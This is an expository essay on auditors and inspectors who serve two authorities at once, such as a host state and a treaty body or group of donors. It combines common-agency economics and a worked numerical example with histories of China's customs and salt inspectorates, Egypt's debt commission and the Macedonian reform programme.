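# Auditors and Inspectors Who Answer to More Than One Authority

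## Who appoints, pays, instructs and dismisses an auditor

Some auditors and inspectors work inside a state or company and answer both to it and to an outside body, such as a treaty organisation, a group of powers or a council of donors. In 1854, for example, foreign consuls at Shanghai nominated inspectors for the Chinese customs house there. Today nuclear inspectors in Europe work under both a regional and a global authority, and a few outside evaluators work inside companies that build artificial intelligence. The people who set up such arrangements have repeatedly argued over whether the outside body should supervise the auditor directly or leave that to the state or company and check the results.

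Suppose a ministry of works is building a road with money from a council of six donor governments. An accountant in the ministry's offices compares invoices with contracts, and an engineer drills cores out of the finished road to measure the asphalt. Both are auditors. An auditor is a person or firm that examines records, systems or conduct against a standard and reports the result. The engineer is also an inspector, an auditor whose work depends on access to a site or technical access to a computer system. The ministry is the host authority, meaning the government, regulator or company in whose territory or premises the auditor works. The donor council is the wider body, the organisation or group of states beyond the host to which the auditor also answers.

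In this example the ministry is both the host and the party under audit, but these roles can belong to different bodies. If the engineer were checking the work of a contractor the ministry had hired, the ministry would have its own good reasons to want accurate findings.

### The separate powers

Accountability consists of several powers, and a different body can hold each one, so saying that the accountant "answers to" the ministry and the council leaves most of the arrangement unspecified.

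| Power | The host holds it | The wider body holds it | Both hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominating | The ministry proposes a firm | The council proposes one | Each puts names on a shortlist |
| Appointing | The ministry signs the contract | The council signs it | The contract needs two signatures |
| Paying | Fees come out of the ministry's budget | Fees come out of the donors' fund | Both pay into an account that neither can freeze alone |
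| Setting the scope | The ministry picks the contracts to examine | The council picks them | Either may add a contract; neither may strike one off |
| Granting access | The ministry decides case by case | The grant agreement lets the council send an auditor anywhere on the site | The council picks the spot and the ministry sends an escort |
| Receiving the report | Only the ministry gets it | Only the council gets it | Both get it on the same day |
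| Redacting or publishing | The ministry cuts passages and decides on release | The council does so | The ministry may cut trade secrets; the council publishes the rest |
| Disciplining | The ministry fines or suspends | The council does so | A joint panel decides |
| Dismissing | The ministry acts alone | The council acts alone | Both must agree, or either may act |
| Granting legal immunity | National law shields the auditor, and the government can lift the shield | Only the council can waive the immunity | A waiver needs both |

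Control over an auditor's access and immunity is harder to transfer than control over appointment, pay, instructions or dismissal. A donor council may have every right of entry on paper, but the ministry's government still controls the premises and the police.

The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019) covers most of these powers for national audit offices, which check their own government's accounts. It is a standard of INTOSAI, the offices' international organisation, whose members first endorsed it in 2007. SAI stands for "supreme audit institution", INTOSAI's name for such an office. Under the standard, the head of the office should have a long, fixed term and immunity from prosecution for acts in the normal course of duty, and should be appointed and removed by a process independent of the executive. The office should choose what to audit, have free access to documents, and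 decide the content and timing of its reports, which it may publish once they have been formally delivered to the proper authority. The executive should not control the office's money, and the office can appeal directly to the legislature if the money runs short.

INTOSAI concedes in the preamble that no audit office meets all of this. *Making SAI independence a reality*, a paper on audit offices in the Commonwealth, describes some that are departments of a finance ministry. The government under audit approves their funding, and in some jurisdictions the head can be removed without proper process. A weakness in one area can undo a protection in another, since a guaranteed right to publish is of little use to an office that cannot hire staff.

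INTOSAI's remedy is mostly to move powers from the executive to the legislature or to the audit office itself. Giving powers to an international body follows the same approach, but with the large difference that a ministry and a council of foreign donors usually don't share a constitution and courts that can settle their disputes, as a legislature and an executive do.

### Four designs

The wider body has the weakest role when it only receives a copy of the report. The ministry appoints, pays and instructs the accountant, reads her report, and forwards it to the donors. If the ministry also has a redaction right, the power to remove material before others see it, the donors see only what the ministry chooses to leave in.

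Under dual reporting, the accountant must herself deliver her findings to both authorities, so the ministry can no longer withhold the report. The ministry may still be able to end her contract the following week, because a duty to report to two bodies does not determine who can dismiss her.

Under direct supervision, the council instructs the accountant, reviews her work and can dismiss her. The ministry gives her access and answers her questions. This makes her loyalty fairly clear, but the council has to know enough about road contracts in a distant country to judge the quality of every audit.

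Second-tier oversight leaves individual audits to the host. The council examines whether the ministry's audit system is sound, or re-tests a sample of its results. If the ministry's engineer has drilled 500 cores, the council might send its own engineer to drill again beside 25 of them. A repeat measurement like this, made by someone else to find out whether the first auditor told the truth, is called a back-check. It is far cheaper than redoing all the work, and the ministry keeps its own line of command. But the council has to choose the 25 spots, and the ministry must not know them in advance.

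Real arrangements mix these. For example, an auditor can report to both authorities while the wider body also re-tests a sample, or one authority can pay the auditor while the other has the power to dismiss them.

### Why the host, and why not

One argument for host control is that an authority that will bear the consequences of a bad audit has a claim to choose the auditor. If a donor-funded road collapses, the minister has to answer to parliament and the courts, and the donors do not. The law also usually gives the host the power to compel documents and punish fraud, which a council of foreigners lacks. The host's consent matters too, because a state or company that has agreed to an arrangement will explain its filing system, while one that resents it can comply with every clause and still obstruct the auditor, for example by keeping key staff on leave. Secrecy is a further reason when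 the audit covers a reactor, an arms factory or unreleased software, since each additional reader could leak information and some members of the wider body may be the host's rivals. Finally, a single superior gives the auditor one set of instructions, whereas two can give her conflicting orders and blame each other when a problem is missed.

A serious objection to all this is that the host may itself be under suspicion. If ministry officials are selling the asphalt, an accountant whom the ministry hires, briefs and can dismiss is reporting the theft to the people responsible for it. Better rules about her independence do not help when the same officials enforce them.

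The weight of the objection depends on who is under suspicion. If a ministry suspects its contractors, it has reason to help an honest auditor, and the council loses little by staying in the second tier. If the suspicion reaches the top of the ministry, host control protects the people it ought to expose. The wider body has its own interests too, since donors who have told their voters that the road is a success may not welcome a report that half of it is missing.

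### One agent, several principals

Economists describe the auditor's position in terms of a principal, who wants a task done and offers rewards for it, and an agent, who does it. In common agency, one agent acts for several principals whose aims differ. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives the general model and distinguishes two kinds. In delegated common agency, several parties choose to hand a decision to the same agent. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already has the decision and several authorities have power over it, as when state and federal governments tax the same firm. An accountant whom the ministry and the council jointly hire is an example of delegated common agency. A ministry employee who acquires a second set of duties by treaty is closer to intrinsic common agency.

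In the model the principals cannot see what the agent does, only how things turn out. Each announces, at the same time as the others and without consulting them, what it will pay for each outcome. The agent looks only at the total, so any principal can cancel the others' offers and put its own preferred scheme in their place. An equilibrium is a set of offers that no principal wants to change in this way. Bernheim and Whinston prove that the combined offer is then always the cheapest way to obtain whatever the agent ends up doing. What goes wrong is the choice of action. In the case where the agent chooses how hard to work, the equilibrium effort *e*₀ satisfies

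*B*′(*e*₀) = (*J* − 1) × *k*

where *J* is the number of principals, *B*′ is the gain to all of them together, after pay, from a little more effort, and *k* is the rise in expected pay needed to call forth that effort, with the odds of each outcome held fixed. Under their conditions (chiefly that the agent dislikes risk and that more effort requires steeper rewards) *k* is positive. With one principal the right-hand side is zero: effort has risen until more of it would bring no further gain. With two or more principals a gain is still there for the taking, and none of them takes it.

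The reason is free-riding. Each principal weighs only its 1/*J* share of the benefit of more effort against the whole extra cost. In the road example, suppose another week of drilling is worth 100 to the ministry and the council together, and the engineer would need 70 in extra reward to do it. They would pay if they acted together, but when they act separately each declines, because its share of the benefit is only 50.

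The loss disappears if the agent is indifferent to risk, has no preference among the possible actions, or already wants to do what the principals jointly want. For example, an engineer who would drill honestly for a flat fee could serve any number of principals without this loss. For other cases, Bernheim and Whinston offer two remedies: a super-principal who pays the principals according to results, or an intermediary who collects their offers and makes the agent a single offer. Both fail if parties barred from dealing directly with the agent make private bargains with the agent anyway. This supports the "one line of command" argument but does not favour the host in particular. A joint board of ministry and council would also work, provided that neither made separate deals with the agent.

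Avinash Dixit applied the economics of incentives to the public sector in *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997) and *Incentives and Organizations in the Public Sector* (2002), which also reviews case studies. In 1996 he had used a common agency model to explain why government agencies typically offer weak financial incentives. Suppose a ministry wants an audit done quickly, a council wants it done thoroughly, and time the accountant spends on one goal is lost to the other. Each authority rewards progress toward its own goal and penalizes progress toward the other's. These rewards and penalties largely cancel out, so the accountant's total reward barely depends on what she does.

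Principals who share a goal can still fail to oversee an agency well. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models two legislative bodies that both value an agency's project and can each pay to audit the agency. Each learns whatever the other finds, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the other. If one audit uncovers the truth with probability π, two uncover it with probability 1 − (1 − π)². The second audit adds 25 percentage points when π = 0.5 but only 16 when π = 0.8. A more accurate audit method can therefore make a second audit less worthwhile, and Gailmard finds that better oversight technology sometimes leaves the principals worse off overall. A ministry and a council face the same problem if each assumes the other is reading the accountant's reports.

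Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011), in *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, reach the opposite result on the amount of monitoring. Their two uncoordinated regulators monitor a firm more than coordinated ones would, become more lenient about its costs, and get less cost-cutting effort from it. The difference depends largely on an assumption. In this model, one regulator's monitoring makes the other's more valuable, while in Gailmard's, a regulator who can get the other's findings for free has less need to monitor. Caro Burnett and Carrasco count regulators who rely on a common auditor as fully coordinated, which is their best case. This arrangement helps with the firm, but the auditor then faces the problem of answering to two authorities.

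Having several principals can also guard against capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firm it regulates. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, show that splitting tasks among self-interested regulators can help because each has less discretion to use in the firm's favour. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, find that having different bodies monitor before and after an accident makes the later investigation more likely and capture less likely. Back-checks by a second authority follow similar reasoning. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, treats separating two regulators as a way to address a government's limited ability to commit itself, with some loss of efficiency. An auditor's security of tenure is a similar commitment, and it is more credible when dismissal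 requires a second authority's consent. All three papers use mathematical models of firms and bureaus, and none tests them on an auditor who serves both a host and a wider body.

### A worked illustration: who can dismiss

The numbers in this example are invented. The engineer finds that the asphalt is too thin. If he reports it, the ministry dismisses him with probability 0.6, and he loses 100 if dismissed. If he conceals it, a back-check catches him with probability *q*, and he loses 200 if caught. His expected loss is 0.6 × 100 = 60 from reporting and 200*q* from concealing, so reporting is better for him only if *q* exceeds 30%.

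If dismissal also requires the council's consent, and the council agrees one time in ten, the chance of dismissal falls to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The expected loss from honesty falls to 6, and the threshold falls tenfold to 3%. If instead either authority may dismiss the auditor alone, and the council does so independently with probability 0.3, he keeps his post only if neither acts, which has probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The chance of dismissal is then 0.72, and the threshold rises to 36%. Adding a second authority therefore makes honesty much easier to sustain if that authority can only veto a dismissal, but slightly harder if it can dismiss the auditor itself.

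That comparison assumes a penalty of 200, but somebody has to impose it. Suppose half of it is the loss of the post and half the loss of a professional licence. The ministry is very unlikely to dismiss an engineer for hiding the ministry's own thin asphalt. Where only the ministry can dismiss, an engineer caught concealing it loses just 100, and the threshold doubles to 60%. Where both must consent, he also keeps his post, and the threshold rises from 3% to 6%. Where either can dismiss, the council removes him by itself, so the penalty stays at 200 and the threshold at 36%. The council's independent power to dismiss, which looked slightly harmful before, is now clearly better than leaving dismissal to the ministry. Requiring both to consent is still best for honest reporting, but it also protects dishonest engineers from dismissal.

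The illustration leaves out a good deal. The ministry has easier ways to pressure the engineer than dismissing him, such as paying late, locking the gate or letting the contract lapse, and it can also offer a bribe. The engineer may fear a small chance of ruin more than the averages suggest, or he may be honest. Because asphalt varies from one metre to the next, a back-check can wrongly fault an engineer who measured correctly. The illustration assumes the council consents one time in ten, but donors who badly want the road open might agree half the time, and the threshold would then be 15% with the original penalty. The arithmetic also excludes the cost of the back-checks, which each authority would prefer the other to pay.

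## China's customs and salt inspectors, 1854 to 1949

Foreigners held senior posts in China's customs service from 1854 and in its salt tax service from 1913. Both services legally belonged to the Chinese government, but foreign governments and banks had claims on the revenue and cared a great deal about who ran the services.

### Customs inspectors at Shanghai

The Treaty of Nanking of 1842 fixed the duties on China's foreign trade and left local Chinese officials to collect them, which they did badly. Willoughby (1927), in *Foreign Rights and Interests in China*, describes wholesale smuggling and corrupt bargains between officials and merchants over how much to pay. Then rebels seized Shanghai and drove the collectors out. Horowitz, in *Robert Hart and the Chinese Maritime Customs Service*, writes that foreign diplomats hoped the ruling Qing dynasty would put down the rising but feared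 that the treaty system might collapse if nobody collected duties in the meantime. For a while, foreign merchants declared their goods to their own consuls and either paid them the duty or gave bonds for it. The consuls were to account to China for the money, and the arrangement gave them a lot of extra work.

In 1854 the British, French and American consuls agreed with the taotai, the senior local official, that three foreign inspectors would run the customs at Shanghai. The consuls nominated one man from each of their countries, and the taotai appointed them. The arrangement was meant to be temporary, but Qing officials kept it after the rising collapsed, and it spread to Canton several years later. By then Horatio Nelson Lay, a former British consular official, had replaced the first British inspector. He became the service's first Inspector General.

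Trade rules drawn up under a treaty of 1858 left China free to choose any British subject to help run the customs, "independently of the suggestion or nomination of any British authority", including the consuls. Britain thus gave up any formal right to nominate, although the wording presupposed a British appointee.

In the early 1860s the customs service came under the Zongli Yamen, China's new foreign office. Customs staff calculated the duty on each foreign cargo, but merchants paid it into Chinese customs banks. The service reported its assessments to Peking, which gave the central government more control over customs revenue than over other taxes. In effect, the Inspector General was auditing merchants and port officials for the Chinese government, which had good reason to want accurate figures.

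China also showed that it could dismiss Lay. He had bought a flotilla of gunboats for the government's war against the Taiping rebels, and it emerged that the British commander had agreed in writing to take orders only from him. After a brief discussion with foreign diplomats, the government dismissed Lay in 1863 and promoted his deputy, Robert Hart.

In his Circular No. 8 of 1864, Hart told the staff that the Inspectorate "is a Chinese, and not a foreign Service", and that they must avoid offending Chinese people and officials. They could propose reforms, but they had to respect the authority of Qing officials. The service had a single line of command, which ended in Peking, and Hart's own power over the staff was close to absolute. *Mélanges d'Histoire et de Géographie Orientales* explains that he was the only official in the service whom the Chinese government chose itself, and that his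 commission, under the Zongli Yamen's seal, let him pick everyone else.

By the end of Hart's career, foreign governments had an influence over the customs service that its legal position did not show. Defeat by Japan in 1895 and the Boxer war of 1900 forced China to borrow heavily abroad to pay indemnities, with customs revenue as security. In 1898 China promised Britain that a British subject would head the service for as long as British trade predominated, and it repeated the promise in 1908. The British minister in Peking also made known which candidates he preferred. In 1907 Japan obtained similar terms for Dairen, a port it leased. The customs commissioner there had to be Japanese, and the Inspector General had to reach an understanding with the Japanese legation about each successor. China resisted foreign influence where it could. In 1906 it moved the service from the foreign ministry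 to a new revenue bureau, and it did not reverse the move when foreign diplomats protested.

So the powers had a strong hold over who got the top job, but this fell short of direct supervision, and in some respects nobody supervised the service closely. Willoughby, a former legal adviser to the Chinese government, complained that the service kept 15% of gross revenue for its running costs, far more than similar services elsewhere, and never published a detailed account of its spending. He also thought Hart could have done much more to train Chinese staff for senior posts. Before 1907 no Chinese employee could hold even a full assistantship.

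Until the revolution of 1911, the Inspector General certified what merchants owed but did not control the money. The Peking government then had the customs receipts deposited in three foreign banks to keep them away from the revolutionaries, and nobody could draw on them without the signature of the Inspector General or his representative.

### The proposal for four auditors

By then the lenders were also asking who would monitor how China spent its loans. In early 1911 American, British, French and German banks were negotiating a loan for currency reform and for development in Manchuria. In February the British ambassador in Washington, Bryce (1911), passed on an American suggestion in *China Railways* that auditors should monitor the money meant for purposes other than currency reform. The Americans expected the auditors to be nationals of the four lending countries. Germany wanted them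 to cover the whole loan. The British ambassador in Berlin, Goschen (1911), reported in *Affairs of China* that Germany argued that China had already accepted such an arrangement for the Tientsin–Pukow railway and that it had worked.

China resisted. The American note mentions the Chinese government's "present attitude" without giving its reasons, and suggests that the four powers might respond by threatening to support no loan at all until China had satisfied them about supervision. The lenders then gave ground. In March the British foreign secretary, Grey (1911), wrote in *Affairs of China* that they would look for one financial adviser, from a country with no stake in the loan, to control the spending and advise on the currency. The Americans suggested a Dutchman. The loan contract required China to state what it needed before each payment and to submit quarterly reports on what it had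 spent. This suggests that China objected more to having its creditors' own nationals supervise its spending than to reporting on it. For the lenders, the reports were a poor substitute for such supervision, because their accuracy depended on China's own bookkeeping.

### The Reorganisation Loan of 1913

The new republic began with almost no income. The provinces had stopped sending taxes to Peking, and earlier lenders had first claim on the customs revenue. In early 1912 the government's representative told a consortium of foreign banks that the republic would want a loan of about £60 million. According to the U.S. State Department, he offered the salt tax as security and proposed to reorganise it. Jordan (1912), the British minister in Peking, soon told the promoter of a rival loan that reorganising the salt revenue "was essentially an international matter".

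On 26 April 1913, President Yuan Shikai's government signed the final contract with five national banking groups for a loan of £25 million at 5% over 47 years. China was guaranteed only 84% of the face value, or £21 million, and a good part of that went straight to existing creditors.

The contract set up a Central Salt Administration in Peking under the Minister of Finance. It had a Chinese chief inspector and a foreign associate chief inspector. Strauss (2023), in *From Colonial India to Semi-Colonial Republican China*, describes how the pairing ran down through the organisation, which became known as the Sino-Foreign Salt Inspectorate. Each of the top 40 or so positions existed twice, with a Chinese and a foreign official holding equal authority, and both signed all the accounts and reports. A false return therefore needed two people to agree to it, one of whom owed his career to the host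 and the other to the lenders. (Strauss calls the Inspectorate's place under the ministry nominal, and says it was an independent actor to all intents and purposes.)

The lenders exercised control mainly through a bank account. All salt dues went into a Chinese Government Salt Revenue Account at the lenders' banks, or at others they approved, and withdrawals needed the signatures of both chief inspectors. The contract required the two men to protect the priority of creditors' claims on the money. The minister could direct the salt administration, but he could not spend the salt tax without a foreigner's signature. If China defaulted, the Maritime Customs would take over the salt administration and run it for the bondholders.

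Controls on spending the loan were looser. The contract limited the proceeds to a list of uses, with estimates attached, that included repaying named debts, disbanding troops, reorganising the salt service and meeting the current expenses of government. China was also creating an audit department, in which the lenders expected foreigners to work. But "current expenses" was a broad category. Strauss notes that the loan gave Yuan the ready cash to crush a rising by his republican opponents in the south, and an auditor checking payments against the list might have found little to object to.

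The foreign secretary told the House of Commons in February that the Chinese government would make the appointments "in consultation with the representatives of the Powers interested" (Hansard, 1913).

The United States had left the consortium before the signing, although it had proposed the auditors two years earlier. In March 1913 the new president, Woodrow Wilson, refused to ask American banks to take part because the conditions seemed to him to "touch very nearly the administrative independence of China itself". He objected to pledging particular taxes, some of them "antiquated and burdensome", and to having foreign agents administer them. He also feared that a government that had encouraged such a loan could end up interfering by force in China's finances, or even its politics.

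### The quarrel over the foreign inspector

In practice, "consultation" let each power delay appointments. The Marlborough Express' *China's Difficulties* (1913) reported that in January 1913 France opposed a Danish candidate for chief inspector because there was no Danish money in the loan. The New Zealand Times' *Chinese Salt Gabelle* (1913) ("gabelle" is an old word for a salt tax) reported that a month later Germany refused to accept a British head unless Britain renewed certain proposals unrelated to the loan. An Irish member of parliament told the Commons that the French also opposed a German mentioned for a post in the audit department. The bargaining also produced an extra post of deputy inspector to keep the peace among the powers, which the service later did without.

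The job went to a Briton, Sir Richard Dane, who had retired early from the Indian Civil Service after running its salt and excise department. He knew no Chinese. The powers had fought hard over his nationality, but once he was in office neither they nor China did much to direct him. The contract gave the chief inspectors charge of licences, reports and the revenue account, and the Inspectorate's Chinese name translates roughly as an office of "review and inspection", but Dane claimed the right to collect the tax himself. He sent the banks what they were due and passed the surplus to the Chinese government. Strauss finds that neither side could oppose him in 1913 and 1914, and that both were soon grateful. The older Chinese salt office was left with little real power.

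London was not steering all this. *Britain's Men on the Spot in China* (2012), a study of the British diplomats and bankers who dealt with Yuan, argues that they were so worried about the weakness of his government that Chinese politicians could to some extent manipulate them, and that working with Britain was a rational choice for Yuan.

### The salt seizure of 1926

By the mid-1920s the government in Peking controlled little beyond the city walls, and generals ran the provinces. In 1926 one of them, Chu Yü-p'u, the military governor of Chihli, seized the revenue of the Changlu salt district near Tientsin. *The Minister in China (MacMurray) to the Secretary of State*, the American minister's message to Washington, reports that the British, French and Japanese ministers were recommending that their governments assemble enough troops and ships at the salt field to end the interference by force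 if it did not stop. The British minister asked whether the United States would join, and Washington declined within two days.

No troops went, and the Ministry of Finance and the salt administration instead negotiated with the general. He would get $300,000 a month in local currency from the district's revenue and in return leave the collectors alone. MacMurray expected the central government to receive about $9 million a year from Changlu instead of the usual $13 million.

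Wilson's fear was reasonable, since the ministers of three lending powers did recommend force over a tax. But the episode also shows how little those powers supervised. Although their ministers agreed on a plan for dealing with an outsider who had taken the money, the Chinese ministry and the inspectors settled the matter without using that plan, and the treasury bore the cost.

The inspectors did keep foreign officials informed when revenue was at risk. During another dispute in 1930, the foreign inspector at Changlu wrote to the American consul general that, on his chief's advice, he had telegraphed the northern commander to ask for the release of the monthly quotas. Johnson forwarded the letter in *The Minister in China (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. By late June the consul general thought the matter settled, and Johnson reported that the salt administration's functions were "unimpaired".

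### The nationalist case, and the abolition of 1927

Chinese nationalists had strong reasons to dislike the Inspectorate. Yuan had signed the loan without the sitting parliament's approval and had used the money against his opponents. After his death, the powers continued to recognise whichever faction held Peking as the government of China, so that faction received the salt surplus. Nationalists in Canton could fairly say that foreign inspectors were collecting a tax from the whole country and sending the proceeds to their enemies.

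Chinese officials also questioned what standing the foreign powers had. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, China's delegate, Wellington Koo, declined to put a promise about the customs administration into a treaty. He pointed out that no treaty required it and that the commitment appeared only in two loan contracts. The nationalist government at Canton was blunter. When the senior foreign diplomat in Peking protested against Canton's new taxes on trade in 1926, its acting foreign minister sent the letter back, saying the sender "lacks juridical sanction".

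As the nationalist armies marched north, they closed the Inspectorate's offices in the territory they took. But once they had a government in Nanjing, in 1927, its finance officials realised that they needed the revenue. Nanjing ordered four district offices to reopen from 1 February 1928, but there were difficulties by April (Hansard, 1928). In June it told the inspectors at Tientsin and Chefoo to stop all payments and put their receipts into Chinese banks. The British foreign secretary complained that these orders entirely ignored the authority of the foreign associate chief inspector (Hansard, 1928). Britain, Japan and France were still asking for the service's restoration in September, according to British Official Wireless' *Note to Nanking*.

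Under the deal that revived the Inspectorate that year, the Ministry of Finance took over the transfer of money to the foreign banks, which had been a crucial part of the lenders' control over the funds. China otherwise chose to keep the service much as it was, with its own recruitment and pay scales.

### Why the Inspectorate lasted

Strauss attributes the Inspectorate's success to insulation, bureaucratisation and simplification. The Inspectorate paid its staff well above government rates, which made them harder to bribe. After the first intake, Chinese recruits entered at the lowest rank through an open examination. Chinese staff of middle rank and above changed districts every three or four years, before they could become too close to the local salt merchants. Rules covered details from the size of the bags to checks on the depot roofs. Dane pressed to replace permits and tolls along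 the road with a single tax at the salt-works, where officers could weigh the salt. The results were easy to measure and unexpectedly good, which gave ministers a reason to protect the service from politicians who wanted its jobs.

This is persuasive, but it leaves out some of the Inspectorate's luck in having two principals who wanted nearly the same thing. In the common agency models, the trouble starts when principals want different things or leave the expense of oversight to each other. The banks and the Chinese government both wanted more salt tax at a lower cost, and the contract had already settled who got paid first, so an inspector could serve both by doing one job well. The Inspectorate's record therefore tells us little about how paired officers would cope where the host government would prefer a worse result.

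Success also meant raising revenue, but the people paying the tax would have judged it differently. Strauss observes that there is no hint in the Inspectorate's records that the tax was unpopular. Yet poor farmers in north China depended on selling salt they scraped from alkaline soil, and when the state tried to tax it in the early 1930s, they protested in large numbers. Some 15,000 people marched in one Henan county in May 1933, and 20,000 protested at Dongming in Shandong that July. The policy helped drive peasants towards the Communists.

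By then the Inspectorate was the government's second-largest source of revenue and had long done more than service the one loan it was created for. The foreigners' position was less secure, and Hansard (1936) records members of parliament in London asking about a reported Chinese law to abolish the foreign staff of the branch offices. The service survived the Japanese invasion and lasted, under various names, until the nationalist government fell in 1949.

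The government's attempts to copy it may be the best evidence of what made it work. When the Ministry of Finance set up a new tax service for factory goods in 1932, it borrowed the separate examination, staff rotation, central control and one tax per item. Strauss does not list paired foreign officers among the features it borrowed, and the new service did well without them. The ministry then tried the same methods on income tax and failed. Factories were relatively few and officers could assess their goods on the spot, but the government never had enough trained people to do the same for incomes.

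## Commissions of the powers in Egypt and Ottoman Macedonia, 1876 to 1909

Decades before the Chinese salt loan, creditor states placed their own nationals in the financial administration of Egypt, then formally part of the Ottoman Empire. The European powers later did something similar in Ottoman Macedonia. In both places, several powers sent delegates to a shared commission, so the delegates could quarrel with one another as well as with the host government.

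### Egypt's debt commission and the Dongola money

By 1876 Egypt's ruler, the Khedive Ismail, could no longer pay his foreign creditors. That year he created the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a commission that received the revenues pledged to his bondholders and passed the money on to them. Creditor states nominated its members, and the Khedive formally appointed them. The commissioners could sue his government in Egypt's mixed courts, where foreign and Egyptian judges together heard cases involving foreigners.

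Twenty years later the Caisse had six members, from Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia, and British troops had occupied Egypt since 1882. In March 1896 an Egyptian army under British command advanced up the Nile to recapture Dongola, in northern Sudan. The Egyptian government asked the Caisse to help pay for the expedition from its General Reserve Fund. According to Hansard, the commissioners voted four to two to grant £500,000, and paid £200,000 of it at once. The French and Russian commissioners called the decision illegal and walked out. According to a cable in Papers Past's *The Dongola Expedition*, the majority had until then always decided how to use the reserves. French bondholders still sued the Caisse and the Egyptian government in the mixed courts.

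The Spectator reported that on 8 June the court of first instance ruled for the bondholders, finding that the four commissioners in the majority had abused their trust. It ordered the refund, with costs, of the £350,000 already spent and forbade the use of the other £150,000. It also charged the French and Russian commissioners, who had lost the vote in March, with enforcing the judgment against their colleagues. The appeal court at Alexandria upheld the ruling on 2 December. As The Spectator understood the decision, any single commissioner could now veto a payment from the fund. The Spectator thought this preposterous, because one commissioner could then stop Egypt from spending its surplus revenue on repelling an invasion.

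The dispute was over whether the majority of commissioners had any right to do what it had voted for. The court could decide that, while a vote could show only which side had more commissioners. The court also heard the bondholders, who had no seat on the Caisse. Egypt had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and the court got the money back. Within a week of the appeal ruling, the Ashburton Guardian's *The Soudan Expedition* reported that the Caisse had recovered its advance.

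The court had no power over the army, which had already taken Dongola. Britain covered the bill, and Hansard shows that in February 1897 ministers asked the Commons for £528,000 to replace the grant, plus interest. In the same debate the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, accused the court of usurping authority that the powers had given to another body. He warned that Britain would think hard in 1898 about renewing the mixed courts, according to Papers Past's *British Forces to Advance*. This was a real threat because the courts had to be renewed every five years. A Dutch monthly, *Elsevier's Geïllustreerd Maandschrift*, took the ruling as proof that the court was free of English influence, while *The Spectator* had complained in June that France and Russia had too much influence over it.

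### The Mürzsteg programme

The powers intervened in Macedonia because of violence, not debt. The name covered three Ottoman provinces, or vilayets (Salonika, Monastir and Kosovo), with fewer than three million people. Bulgaria, Greece and Serbia all wanted to take them. In August 1903 a Macedonian revolutionary organisation rose against Ottoman rule, and the Ottoman army defeated it within three months. Austria-Hungary and Russia then drew up a programme of nine articles at Mürzsteg, in Austria. Sultan Abdülhamid II reluctantly accepted it on 25 November (Akhund 2014, *Stabilizing a Crisis and the Mürzsteg Agreement of 1903*).

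An Ottoman Inspector General, Hilmi Pasha, ran the reforms. The Sultan had appointed him the year before and trusted him. Austria-Hungary and Russia each attached a "civil agent" to him for two years. The agents had to accompany him everywhere and tell him about the needs of the Christian population and the abuses of local officials. Akhund quotes two other duties, to send their recommendations to the ambassadors at Constantinople and to inform their own governments of everything that happened.

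The agents reported to two authorities but had almost no other power. They toured the provinces, visited prisons and took down peasants' complaints, but Ottoman officers escorted them and Ottoman officials decided what to do about each complaint. Akhund thinks their constant presence had some moral influence on Hilmi Pasha, but finds that Hilmi kept them under close supervision. Lord Newton, a persistent critic of the programme in the House of Lords, said in 1905 that an agent was little more than an "official or semi-official spectator".

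The programme also brought foreign officers into the gendarmerie, the rural police, under an Italian general, Emilio De Giorgis. Five powers took a sector each: Austria-Hungary at Uskub (now Skopje), Italy at Monastir, Russia around Salonika, France at Serres and Britain at Drama. Germany wanted to stay on good terms with the Sultan, so it took responsibility only for the gendarmerie school. The powers had planned to start with 60 officers and increase the number to 200, but the Sultan objected, and they sent only 48 between 1904 and 1908.

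Each officer signed a two-year contract and entered the Ottoman army at a higher rank than he held at home. General de Robilant, an Italian who took over the reorganisation in 1908, acknowledged that he was in Ottoman service but called his position "essentially an international one". The Sultan made sure the position carried no command. Colonel Vérand, the head of the French mission, had to remind his men that "you do not have the right to give orders". The officers could inspect, train and advise, and they helped establish 184 guard posts. They could ask for the dismissal of gendarmes they thought incompetent, but Ottoman officials left such requests pending indefinitely.

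Reporting was awkward for the officers because peasants brought them complaints about the officers' new employer, the Ottoman administration. Several officers took the peasants' side in their reports. The officers passed complaints to the civil agents or the ambassadors, who only occasionally raised them with the Ottoman authorities. By 1908, nobody had settled how far an officer should go in denouncing his employer.

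### The fight over the Financial Commission

The provinces could not afford the reforms. Their combined deficit had passed 600,000 Turkish pounds, and many officials had gone unpaid for months. In January 1905 Austria-Hungary and Russia proposed to hand the provinces' finances to the Imperial Ottoman Bank, with six inspectors under the control of the bank, Hilmi Pasha and the civil agents. The Ottoman government wanted to raise customs duties from 8% to 11% instead. It also made its own agreement with the bank, which would handle salaries and other payments and advance up to 100,000 liras when needed. Ünver (2020), in *Zorlayıcı Diplomasi”nin İzleri*, uses Ottoman, French and British documents to trace the year-long dispute that followed.

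Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, objected to both schemes in a Lords debate in July (Hansard 1905). He said that neither guaranteed that Macedonia's needs would come first or that money would reach the services it was meant for. The Ottoman plan had no outside control, and the other left control to Austria-Hungary and Russia alone. Lansdowne wanted all the powers to share it. He thought that the police and the courts depended on sound finances, since officials without proper pay would be apathetic or corrupt.

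Britain also had less public reasons, according to Radovich's *Britain's Macedonian Reform Policy, 1903–1905* (1981). Ministers distrusted Russia's aims in the Balkans, wanted to protect British commerce and feared an outcry at home over atrocities. In January 1905 Lansdowne suggested a commission with executive powers over justice and finance, which would have brought Macedonia close to self-government. Radovich argues that Britain knew it could not get this and used the idea to push Austria-Hungary and Russia into smaller reforms. Those two powers in turn warned the Porte that if it rejected their moderate programme, it would face a harsher British one.

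On 8 May 1905 the powers sent the Porte a compromise. Britain, France, Germany and Italy would each name a financial delegate, and the delegates would form a commission with Hilmi Pasha and the civil agents. "We do not dethrone them; we associate other delegates with them," Lansdowne said of the agents.

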